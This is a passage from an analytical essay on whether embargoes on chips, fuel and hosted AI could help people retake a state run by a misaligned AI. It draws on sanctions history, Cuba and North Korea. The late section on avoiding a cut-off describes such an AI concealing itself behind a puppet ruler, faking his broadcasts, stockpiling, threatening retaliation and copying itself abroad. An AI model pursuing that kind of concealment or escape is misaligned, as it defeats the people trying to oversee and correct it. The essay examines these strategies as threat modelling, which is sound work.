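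The US loosened its chip controls about three years after they began, then tightened them again within a year. A captured state that started with ten times the chips it needed and lost 9% of them a year could wait 26 years for new supplies, and one short relaxation in that time would be enough to restock it. The Khaleej Times report says each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. That many would cover 900 replacements a year for more than eighty years, if spares kept that long in storage.

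China's behaviour is harder to interpret. It turned away chips that its companies wanted, because it was trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. An AI-controlled state that did the same would be less exposed by the time a cut-off began, but it would have fewer good chips in the meantime. The policy would help only if the state had enough time to develop its own supply first.

### Checking where a chip is

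Smugglers can falsify a chip's destination on customs papers, so some engineers and lawmakers want to use the chip itself to help verify its location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. By the end of that year, Nvidia was developing location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

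The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key that no other device has and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the distance to the chip can be no more than

d = 200 × t / 2

where d is in kilometres and t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. A reply after four milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method therefore works best with many servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and it fails if a thief can copy the key.

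Location checks could make resale much riskier. If a company in Malaysia bought 2,000 processors and they stopped responding to the checks, the seller could refuse the company's next order. The checks would help most before and during an embargo, when the captured state was buying through fronts in other countries.

The checks would do little about chips the state already had. A licensed data centre in Abu Dhabi would pass every test, because its chips would be where they should be. To make those chips stop working, the manufacturer would also have to build in a permission that expired unless somebody renewed it. China's suspicion of the H200 suggests that buyers would respond by choosing other chips if they could, and looking for alternatives if they couldn't.

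### Withdrawing a hosted model

The June 2026 order that shut off Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, is a much better example of a working cut-off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and did not explain the national-security concern in detail. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, says the company complied within hours.

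The order even covered foreign nationals working at Anthropic. It took effect immediately and lasted until 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so dependent states lost access only to the best systems.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, a confidential instruction that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. No foreign government had to agree to it, and Congress did not vote. The government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic objected publicly, saying the technique revealed nothing that other available models could not also find, but it obeyed.

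The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter covers military intelligence in certain countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners everywhere. It also argues that letting someone use a model remotely may not "release" any technology, since the user never sees the model's weights. A company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Such legal doubts matter little when a suspension lasts eighteen days, but a court could overturn one that had to last for years.

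The episode shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model within hours when the provider cooperates, but the customer would not necessarily be helpless afterwards. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Hacking results are a poor guide to how well a model would run a ministry, but a state with its own computers could download such a model in advance and use it to keep part of its administration working.

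Using the power to cut off supplies also weakens it. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States might deny them GPS in a crisis.

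### Who would have to agree

The number of governments needed for a cut-off varies enormously between imports.

| Import | Governments that would have to act | Likeliest way round |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted American AI | The United States | A downloaded open-weight model |
| New AI chips | The United States, Taiwan and South Korea, plus China for Huawei's chips | Smuggling through third countries |
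| Parts and service for chip factories | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Second-hand machines |
| Drones, motors and batteries | China | Stockpiles and smaller producers |
| Common electronics | Almost every trading country | Resellers |

Western governments have kept such a coalition together before. During the Cold War, they coordinated restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which lasted more than forty years. Its members shared an enemy and mostly depended on American protection. Even so, investigators found in 1987 that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold high-tech equipment to the Soviet Union, according to Observer. The US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products for at least two years, and the company's chairman and president resigned within hours.

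CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much weaker. It makes decisions by consensus and Russia is still a member, so governments that wanted to punish Russia had to organise outside it. An AI that captured a member state would gain that state's veto.

The core of the coalition against Russia has held together, though with difficulty. Hungary was blocking a new set of European sanctions in July 2025, but by July 2026 the EU had adopted its twenty-first set. Goods got past the controls mainly because China, Türkiye, the Emirates and others never joined. These few cases are too different to yield a success rate, but they suggest that keeping members is easier than recruiting outsiders.

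Pressure can sometimes persuade an outsider to cooperate. Feldstein and Brauer describe how American officials pushed G42, the Emirati AI company, to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive complained that the company could not work with both sides. G42 chose the Americans because it needed their chips. China has much less reason to give way, and it could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

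The United States and the governments that host its chip suppliers could by themselves stop most large shipments of AI chips to a Gulf autocracy, but not shipments of Huawei's chips or drone parts. Blocking almost any of Russia's supplies would require China's agreement. If the captured state were China, the main reseller, then the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could block most of the advanced equipment it still imports, but they would lose some of their largest customers.

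A misaligned AI might be easier to unite against than Russia, because it could threaten China as much as the United States. But governments would first have to agree that an AI was in charge. If the old ruler still gave speeches, an automated autocracy could look from abroad like an ordinary dictatorship that had bought many computers, and countries that profited from the trade would have a strong incentive to see it that way.

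## What has happened to autocracies that were cut off?

The fourth step of the reply to Harari is that people can retake a state once a cut-off has weakened it. No AI-run state exists to test this on, so the closest evidence comes from human dictatorships that lost vital supplies. Their economies often shrank sharply, but most of the rulers stayed in power.

### Cuba in 2026

The United States has embargoed trade with Cuba since 1962, but for years the island got cheap oil from Venezuela. That ended in January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. On 29 January, President Trump signed an order threatening extra tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil, according to *Cuando los apagones en Cuba se leen desde la distancia*, a commentary from the Cuban state broadcaster CNC TV Granma. In October the US Coast Guard announced that it had intercepted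 a tanker bound for the island.

The blockade still has gaps. American exporters themselves sold Cuba 343,000 barrels of fuel in September, according to official US figures in The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026).

Cuba's single national grid gets about 40% of its electricity from 16 thermal generating units, and most of the plants date from the 1960s and 1970s. On 16 October a fire stopped one unit when eight others were already out of service. The state power company expected to have 740 megawatts that evening, against demand of 2,900, and to cut off 75.5% of the country simultaneously. That was the highest share since the company began publishing such figures in 2022, according to Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026). Infobae's *Cuba se queda a oscuras* (2026) reports that by the end of the month some places had gone 70 to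 89 hours without power. The deficit has eased only slightly since then, and on 2 December the company expected 1,135 megawatts against demand of 2,800.

In an ordinary shortage, the power company switches off some districts to keep the rest running, whereas a total collapse takes down the whole grid. The independent Cuban newspaper 14ymedio, in *Nueva desconexión parcial del sistema eléctrico nacional*, counted eight total collapses in 2026 by 27 October, the latest on 18 September. On 2 December, América TeVé's *DÍAZ-CANEL PROMETE EMPLEO Y “JUSTICIA SOCIAL” con la transición energética* (2026) put the number at nine but didn't date the ninth, so eight is the safer figure.

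To restart the grid, engineers power up small separate networks, use them to start the large plants, and then join everything together. This can easily go wrong. On 3 August the grid collapsed for the second time in 24 hours, just as engineers were about to reconnect several plants, according to Público's *Dos apagones en 24 horas* (2026).

### Blockade or neglect?

Cuba's president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, blames the United States for the blackouts, but Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in March that they "have nothing to do with us" and blamed equipment from the 1950s (The Rio Times, *Cuba's Leader Says US Embargo Costs Lives*, 2026).

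There is good evidence that Cuba's government neglected the power system. For years it put money into hotels that stood mostly empty. Official figures show that electricity, gas and water together received about 11% of investment in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Their share rose to 37% only in 2025, when the crisis was well under way (elDiarioAR's *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo*). One Soviet-built plant had 349 recorded incidents in 2026, and all three of its units were down on 13 November (Infobae's *La central Ernesto Guevara queda completamente fuera del sistema eléctrico* (2026)).

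The dates of the collapses support both accounts. Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) counted eleven total collapses from 2022 to 14 July 2026. At least three of the eight in 2026 came after that date, so at most five of the eleven happened in 2026 and at least six in the four years before. So the grid was already failing while Venezuelan oil still arrived. But eight collapses in ten months is more than six times the earlier rate, and the loss of fuel is the most obvious change. The blockade probably turned a failing grid into one that barely works, and it might have done much less damage to a well-maintained one.

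An automated autocracy would probably start in better condition. A Gulf state with new power stations and large fuel stocks could withstand a cut-off far longer than Cuba has.

### The government's response

None of this has removed the government. Entrevue's *Cuba under Embargo* (2026) reported in late November that the government had not yielded, the year's protests were much smaller than those of July 2021, and police surveillance had increased. The human rights group Cubalex documented 766 protests in the first half of the year. On 30 November, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Díaz-Canel a 2.5% chance of leaving office by the end of the year.

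Cuba's government has opened whole sectors of the economy to private business and foreign investors but has not offered political concessions. Talks with Washington stalled over an American demand that Díaz-Canel leave office, according to Vasquez (2026), in *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic*.

Officials also decide who gets the remaining electricity. When the whole province of Granma lost power on 13 November, sites the authorities considered vital ran on emergency generators (Infobae's *Una avería en la línea de 110 kilovoltios deja sin electricidad* (2026)). But protest can sometimes change these decisions. elDiarioAR describes a woman named Caridad who, after more than 72 hours without electricity, went with her neighbours to the local Communist Party office. The authorities turned the power back on for a few hours. The police could have arrested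 her for protesting. Since July 2021, courts have tried more than 1,200 Cubans for opposing the government.

### North Korea after 1991

North Korea lost its main supplier more suddenly than Cuba did. The Soviet Union had sold it oil and machinery cheaply and largely on credit. From 1991 the Soviet government wanted world prices in hard currency, which North Korea didn't have. The failing ally made this decision for commercial reasons, but it affected supplies much as an embargo would have.

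The North published almost no statistics, so the best-known figures are estimates by South Korea's central bank and statistics agency.

| | 1990 | Lowest point | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil imports | 2.5 million tonnes | 0.3 million (1999) | 87% |
| Electricity generation | 27.7 terawatt-hours | 17.0 (1998) | 39% |
| Steel production | 3.4 million tonnes | 0.9 million (1998) | 72% |
| Total economic output | 100 (index) | about 71 (1998) | 29% |

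Electricity supply fell less than oil supply because North Korea had its own coal and hydroelectric dams. Farming suffered badly because it depended on electric pumps, tractor fuel and factory-made fertiliser, and floods in 1995 made the food shortage worse. *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact* (Goodkind and West, 2001) estimated 600,000 to one million excess deaths in the late 1990s, in a population of about 22 million. *Demographic Changes in North Korea* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) used a later census and estimated 240,000 to 420,000.

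Kim Il Sung, North Korea's only leader since its founding, died in July 1994, near the start of the famine. His son took over without a successful challenge, and his grandson rules today.

Part of the explanation is that the cut-off was never complete. China took over as the main supplier of fuel, and foreign governments sent large amounts of food. Under a 1994 agreement to freeze North Korea's reactors, an American-led consortium promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, more than the country's annual crude oil imports at their lowest.

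The government also chose who would go hungry. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) describes how it stopped sending food to the north-eastern provinces while protecting the army and the capital. When foreign food aid arrived, the government cut its commercial food imports, which freed money for other uses. Ordinary people survived by trading in illegal markets, which the state mostly tolerated.

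Finally, the ruling family had long prepared for disloyalty. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) lists its methods, including rewards for the elite, several security agencies that watch one another, and punishment of whole families for one person's offence. These measures made it hard for anyone near the centre to organise a coup, however bad conditions became elsewhere.

### What the sanctions studies count

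It isn't possible to tell from two long-lived regimes how often a cut-off works. Political scientists have collected many more cases, though most involved milder pressure than either country faced.

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. Its third edition (2007), written with Barbara Oegg, covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It scores each episode from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts nine or more as a success. A partial concession that sanctions helped to produce scores three on each scale, so it just qualifies.

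By this standard, 70 of the 204 episodes (34%) succeeded. The rate was 51% when the goal was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and 31% when it was to change a regime or make it more democratic.

Robert Pape reached a far lower figure, about 4%, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the previous edition and accepted only five. In his view, force had settled 18 of the others, the target had conceded nothing in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge.

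Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war. People trying to remove a misaligned AI would be willing to use both, so an embargo that weakened a state before a successful invasion would count as useful to them, though Pape would exclude it. The success rate that matters to them may therefore be closer to Hufbauer and colleagues' figure than to Pape's. But even 31% is less than half of the 64% chance of reversal that the autocracy needed to break even in the invented example at the start.

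More recent datasets correct some of the earlier ones' omissions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. Including threats matters because governments that are going to give in often do so when threatened, so those that actually face sanctions tend to be more stubborn. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020) covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, in which the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. Its measure of success relies partly on governments' own statements, so it probably overstates how often sanctions work.

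### Why personal dictators are vulnerable

One result seems to favour the reply to Harari. In *Dealing with Tyranny*, Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010) studied authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997 and found that sanctions made personal dictators more likely to lose office, sometimes through a coup. Sanctions had little effect on the leaders of military governments or states with a strong ruling party. Cuba, which has a ruling party, fits this pattern. North Korea fits less clearly because it has a ruling party but is also a family dictatorship.

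Escribà-Folch and Wright explain their result through patronage. A personal dictator buys the loyalty of generals and relatives, often with money from foreign trade or aid, and when the money runs out, they have less reason to protect him. Rafael Trujillo had ruled the Dominican Republic for three decades when men from his own circle shot him dead in 1961, less than a year after other American states imposed sanctions. An AI at the centre of a state would be an extreme case of personal rule, so it might be especially vulnerable too, but this explanation would apply only if the AI also depended on buying loyalty.

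Machines need electricity and spare parts, but not a share of the profits. If an AI controlled the army directly, a shortage would leave it with less to spend but wouldn't give any armed group a reason to turn against it. The finding would apply better to an AI that still ruled through a human dictator and his generals. An embargo might then cause a coup, though the new ruler could keep using the same AI.

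### Losing capacity and losing power

The United Nations imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, and the economy collapsed, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power. He crushed a large uprising in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years, until an American-led army invaded.

A simple budget explains why this can happen. If C is the electricity a state has left and K is the amount its coercive forces need, the ruler can keep them running as long as C is greater than K. Everyone else shares

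C − K

Cutting off a country reduces the resources available to it. If the ruler takes a fixed amount first, the rest of the population bears the whole loss, and the ruler gets less only once everyone else has nothing left.

For an automated police force, K could be small. The ratio of power to processors quoted earlier implies that 10,000 AI chips, the illustrative number an AI might need to stay in control, would use 13 to 18 megawatts. Ten thousand patrol robots drawing half a kilowatt each would add 5 megawatts. The total is about 20 megawatts, less than 3% of the 740 megawatts Cuba expected to have on the evening of its record cut. Supply would have to fall below 1% of normal demand before the AI ran short.

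Even a total collapse of the grid might be manageable. Diesel generators use roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so generating 20 megawatts would take about 120,000 litres a day, or 750 barrels. American exporters alone sold Cuba fifteen times that amount in September.

These figures depend heavily on how much work a chip can do. If an AI needed 100,000 chips, they would use up to 180 megawatts, almost a quarter of what Cuba expected to have that evening. An AI that needed a million could not have run them. But an AI could cut power to other work before its chips, and with machines in place of workers and soldiers, it would lose much less than Cuba's government does by letting people go without electricity. Protesting at the party office would achieve nothing unless the AI had some reason to care whether people were angry.

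### Police in a blackout

A country can have enough electricity in total but still lack it where it's needed. A data centre can have its own generators, but police work happens on thousands of streets. Robots and drones need charging points there, cameras need power, and all of them need a data network for the AI to direct them from the centre. Phone masts often have only a few hours of backup battery power. In Caridad's town the mobile signal is weak even early in the morning, and she usually can't hold a video call with her son.

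Human police depend much less on all this. They can walk through a dark neighbourhood, recognise the people who live there and follow orders they received the day before.

| Shortage | Human police | Automated police |
|---|---|---|
| One night without electricity | Patrol with torches | Work until their batteries run down |
| A month without electricity | Continue if they have food | Need a generator or solar panels at every charging point |
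| No phone or data network | Act on standing orders and local knowledge | Can do only what their onboard software allows |
| No spare parts | Lose vehicles and radios | Lose the officers themselves |
| No wages and little food | May desert, take bribes or join a coup | Carry on |

No country has an automated police force, so this comparison is based on how the equipment works, not on experience. It suggests that automated forces would fail differently from human ones, which usually fail when enough people in them decide to stop obeying, and that may never happen. A network outage could stop all the machines at once, but they could be working again within hours.

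A night without power would give people a chance that North Koreans never had. But they would have to know that the machines had stopped, and act together before the power returned, without working phones. An outsider who could choose when the power failed, by sabotaging the network during an invasion, would be far better placed to use the outage than people who discovered it by accident.

The AI could guard against this by putting solar panels and batteries on its masts, or by giving each robot enough onboard computing to work alone. It could also keep some human police and feed them first, as North Korea did with its army. That would take few resources and protect against blackouts, but the AI would again rely on people who can disobey. These officers might be the first to change sides if they saw the machines failing.

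### Running the country afterwards

Even if the AI's forces fail, people still have to organise themselves, occupy key sites and keep essential services running, probably within days. Cities need pumped water, hospitals need power, and shops need some way to take payment.

Cuba can restart its grid after a collapse because it has engineers who know which plants to start first. A country that had left this to an AI for ten years might have very few such engineers. They would have to do one of the hardest jobs in the industry from old manuals, and the AI might have rebuilt the plants since those were written. If they made a mistake, the grid could collapse again, as Cuba's did in August.

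The people trying to remove the AI would be tempted to leave it running and ask it for help. That might save lives in the first week, but they would then depend on the AI and could not be sure it was telling them the truth. A safer plan would need outside engineers, portable generators and simple control software, all ready before the AI stopped.

Iraq shows how badly a transition can go even with a large foreign army present. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party, who included many experienced administrators. Looters had already stripped ministries and power facilities. That summer Baghdad had long blackouts in extreme heat, and an insurgency followed. Recovery could be harder after an automated autocracy, because its people might not have run these services for years, whereas Iraqis had run them only a few months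 earlier.

An embargo could help a little here, because people who took over from broken machines would relearn the work. But an AI that was short of power might close the service instead.

### The human cost

Life expectancy in Cuba fell from 78.8 years in 2020 to 74.4 in 2025, according to the head of the World Health Organization, whose visit to Havana Último Segundo's *Expectativa de vida em Cuba cai pela primeira vez* (2026) describes. All of that fall came before the oil blockade. So did the rise in infant mortality, which the health ministry's own figures put at 4.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 2020 and 9.9 in 2025. (The WHO chief gave about 4 for 2020.)

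He linked one figure directly to the blockade, a fall in survival among children with cancer from 85% to 65%. Doctors usually measure cancer survival over several years, so part of that fall may have begun before the blockade. He blamed the sanctions and internal problems, and asked the United States to lift the fuel blockade at once, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Lebenserwartung erstmals gesunken* (2026).

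14ymedio's *Por primera vez desde 1950, cae la esperanza de vida en Cuba* puts more of the blame on the government. The newspaper argues that no American law stops Chinese companies from selling Cuba medicines, but that Cuba has failed to pay its Chinese debts. But a lack of fuel also makes every part of a hospital harder to run, and more than 100,000 Cubans, over 20,000 of them children, are waiting for operations. A speaker at the UN's *Member States briefing on the situation in Cuba* recalled that even a UN agency there got about 20 litres of fuel a week.

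*Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) associates sanctions imposed without UN backing with about 564,000 deaths a year worldwide, and finds no clear effect for UN sanctions. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found almost the opposite pattern, with UN sanctions shortening lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American ones by about half a year. Both studies find that some sanctions kill people, but countries under sanctions are often already at war or badly governed, which makes it hard to separate the causes.

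An AI could also lie about the harm an embargo does. *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that Saddam's government manipulated a 1999 survey to make child deaths look far higher than they were. A government that controlled every hospital record could falsify the data more thoroughly, and foreign voters might then demand an end to the embargo.

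Some people would accept severe harm to a country's population to stop a misaligned AI from taking permanent control there, especially if it could go on to attack other countries. But the people harmed would be those living under the AI, and they would have had no say. The case for cutting the country off also depends on a good chance that doing so would free them, and it has not freed people in Cuba or North Korea.

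The budget above suggests that withholding fuel for years would be a mistake, because the AI would take what it needed first, and hospitals and water pumps would run out long before its data centres did. AI chips, factory tools and drone parts are better targets because few civilians need them to stay alive, but withholding them would take years to weaken the AI. Cutting off fuel makes more sense for a few days just before a rescue force arrives, when shutting down phone masts and charging points might help the people trying to take the country back.

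## What could the AI do to avoid or deter a cut-off?

Cuba and North Korea lost their supplies first and adapted afterwards. An AI that foresaw a cut-off could try to stop foreign governments from ordering one. Their decision depends roughly on three quantities: the probability p that a misaligned AI is running the state, the harm B that a cut-off would prevent if one is, and the cost C of the cut-off to themselves. They have reason to act when

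p × B > C

The AI can lower p, the probability governments assign to an AI being in charge, by hiding. It can lower B, the harm a cut-off would prevent, by moving abroad or by needing fewer imports, for example because it has stockpiled goods. It can raise C, the harm a cut-off would cause, by threatening to retaliate. Suppose B is ten times C. Governments should then act once they think it 10% likely that an AI is in charge. If the AI's threats triple C and its stockpiles halve B, governments would have to be 60% sure.

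### Keeping the ruler as the public face

The easiest way for the AI to avoid a cut-off is to leave the old ruler in place. He keeps giving speeches and receiving ambassadors, and foreign companies keep selling to his country. He may not even know that he has lost control if he reads only the AI's reports and signs what it drafts.

An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that much depends on identifying an AI as the culprit. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game, held from spring 2025. In each, eleven to fourteen officials, former officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers. They were first told that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story,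 they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. It would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first days could rule out the right response later.

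In the game, the script gave the answer after a week. Real investigators might take much longer, and in a captured autocracy there might be no attack to investigate. Arrests, censorship and large orders for chips are normal for a dictatorship. Refusing entry to foreign inspectors wouldn't prove much either, because a human dictator would probably refuse them too.

The weak point of this plan is the ruler. He has more reason than anyone to tell outsiders what has happened, and he will eventually die. Officials may notice that he no longer changes his mind, and some may defect. The AI could fake his broadcasts, but a head of state who never meets anyone in person attracts attention. To stay concealed, the AI also has to avoid making threats that would be out of character for him.

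Smith and colleagues' players looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. Chip suppliers could likewise limit large shipments to any autocracy that refused inspections, without having to establish who was in charge there. They would lose a lot of business from ordinary dictatorships, which is one reason they might not do it.

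### Stockpiling before the break

An AI that stays hidden can use the time to buy spare parts and build domestic substitutes. Keeping 10,000 chips running for ten years at 9% annual attrition takes about 9,000 spares. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $270 million, less than a twentieth of the price of the Emirates' new solar and battery project.

Such purchases need not look suspicious, because ordinary governments might make them too. Barnett warns that governments expecting a global ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand to keep unmonitored computing power. But other countries may not believe an innocent explanation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China hoarding chips and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI, when it is really preparing a national cloud service.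 A captured state could provoke a cut-off in the same way, before its reserve was large enough to help it withstand one.

Some goods, including photoresist and batteries, also deteriorate in storage, and spare chips of a single design could all have the same hidden flaw, as Titan's circuit boards did.

Waiting is risky for the AI too. The ruler might replace it with a newer model, or foreign investigators might get better tools for detecting it. Other countries can also use the time to find new suppliers of whatever the captured state sells, which would weaken any threat to withhold it.

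### Withholding goods that others need

China has tried this response on a large scale. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), many observers saw the ban as retaliation for tighter American controls on chip technology. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the seventeen rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. The requirement applied to sales to every country, including sales of magnets made from those metals.

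China's total rare-earth exports fell only 15.6% between March and April, according to Reuters' *China's export controls see April rare earth shipments tumble on month* (2025). Most of the effect is not visible in that total, because exports of the seven listed elements had almost stopped while the other ten were still being shipped. Heinlein (*China's REE export controls*, 2025) and the market-research firm Adamas Intelligence give separate figures for the United States. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) tracked the minerals that China had restricted earlier.

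| Chinese exports | Measured change in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Listed rare earths to the United States | From over $20 million in March to under $1 million by July | Heinlein |
| Magnets to the United States | 46 tonnes in May, 93% below the previous year's monthly average | Adamas Intelligence |
| Gallium, worldwide | Near zero; European price up 365% | Swedish Institute of International Affairs |
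| Germanium, worldwide | Down 60%; price up 400% | Swedish Institute of International Affairs |
| Antimony, worldwide | Near zero; price up 437% | Swedish Institute of International Affairs |

The shortage disrupted factories within weeks. Ford briefly stopped making its Explorer in Chicago in May because a supplier had run short of magnets. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift, and several European parts makers shut down production lines, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Magnet exports recovered faster than raw material exports.

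On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls. According to Global Trade Alert, foreign companies would have needed China's approval from December to export magnets in which Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and China planned to refuse most military buyers. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Three weeks later, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce.

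Both sides made concessions. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). It also reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to foreign subsidiaries half-owned by blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China suspended the October controls and the mineral ban for about a year and dropped a 24% tariff on American goods, but it kept the April licences. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions into January 2027. An analyst told Voice of America that exporters of the minerals still needed licences and could not sell to the American military.

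China therefore won a delay to one American export control within about seven months of the April licences. But Trump still refused to allow sales of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He approved the older H200 that December, reportedly for other reasons.

This kind of retaliation requires a product that buyers cannot quickly get elsewhere. New rare-earth refineries and magnet factories cost billions of dollars and take years to get permits, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute. Few autocracies other than China sell anything comparable. The Emirates mainly export oil and gas, which other countries also sell, so withholding them would raise prices for everyone but leave few buyers without supply.

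The dispute is also an imperfect guide to how governments would behave if they feared an AI takeover. A shortage of magnets for car factories is a good reason to compromise over tariffs, but it might not be a good enough reason to leave a misaligned AI in control of a country. Much would depend on how likely governments thought it was that an AI was in charge. Ministers who were only 20% sure would find it hard to defend factory closures to voters.

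### Placing copies abroad

An AI with copies in other countries could survive the loss of the state it had captured. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider an escaped AI that copies itself to scattered data centres. Each copy needs only a few chips. But to last, the copies would have to obtain computing power, move to new servers and cope with attempts to shut them down. Barnett notes that some systems might manage this and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

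Controlling a state would make it easier for the AI to copy itself abroad. State companies can rent foreign data centres for ordinary business, and a government can publish its national model for anyone to download. The largest open models are about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If other governments waited for proof before cutting the state's network links, they would probably be too late.

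The copies would have no army or police, and someone would have to pay for their chips. If investigators found copies in Chinese data centres, China would also have a strong reason to join an embargo it had ignored.

Escape would still weaken the reply to Harari more than the AI's other responses would, because that reply depends on the AI being confined to one country. A cut-off might help people retake the captured country while the same AI kept running in a dozen others. Their control of the government would last only if they could also keep the surviving copies out of it.

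### Japan after the oil embargo

A state that cannot buy what it needs might try to take it. Japan, the standard example, got about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets. Britain and the Dutch government-in-exile, whose colony in present-day Indonesia had the region's largest oilfields, followed. The freeze soon became a nearly complete oil embargo.

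Japanese planners calculated how long they could last. According to records translated in Nobutaka Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), they expected to have 8.4 million kilolitres of oil in December and to use 5.2 million in the first year of a war, or about 433,000 a month. Wells and synthetic-fuel plants at home would supply about 46,000 a month. If they kept 1.5 million in reserve, the rest would last

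(8,400,000 − 1,500,000) / (433,000 − 46,000) ≈ 18 months

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and British and American possessions in Asia in December, little more than four months after the freeze. Every month of waiting used up oil the navy would need for fighting, while the American fleet was growing. By early 1942 Japan had captured the Dutch oilfields, but it still had to ship the oil home. American submarines and aircraft sank so many tankers that almost no oil was arriving by 1945.

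An AI would face a similar deadline if it lost its fuel. A chip embargo would put it under much less pressure, because at 9% annual attrition it would lose only about an eighth of its chips in eighteen months. But the growth of foreign computing power could also create a deadline, and an AI that expected to have to fight eventually might prefer to fight early.

Seizing chip supplies would be harder than seizing oil. An army that captured TSMC's factories would get machines that need foreign engineers and parts, and the staff might refuse to work or might already have fled. Capturing a neighbour's data centre would be more useful, because its chips already work. A Gulf state could add to its stock of chips that way, but it would start a war with its neighbours and probably with the United States.

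### Did the fear of blockade cause expansion?

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues more broadly that the threat of economic isolation, which was meant to prevent wars, made some governments hurry to seize resources they might later be unable to buy. The Allied blockade of the First World War had caused terrible hunger in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the League of Nations, founded in 1920, made the threat of isolation its main weapon against aggressors. According to Mulder, governments that expected to be targets tried to become self-sufficient, and when they lacked resources at home, they looked for territory that had them. The League's sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935 failed to save Ethiopia, but they strengthened the German case for producing fuel and rubber at home.

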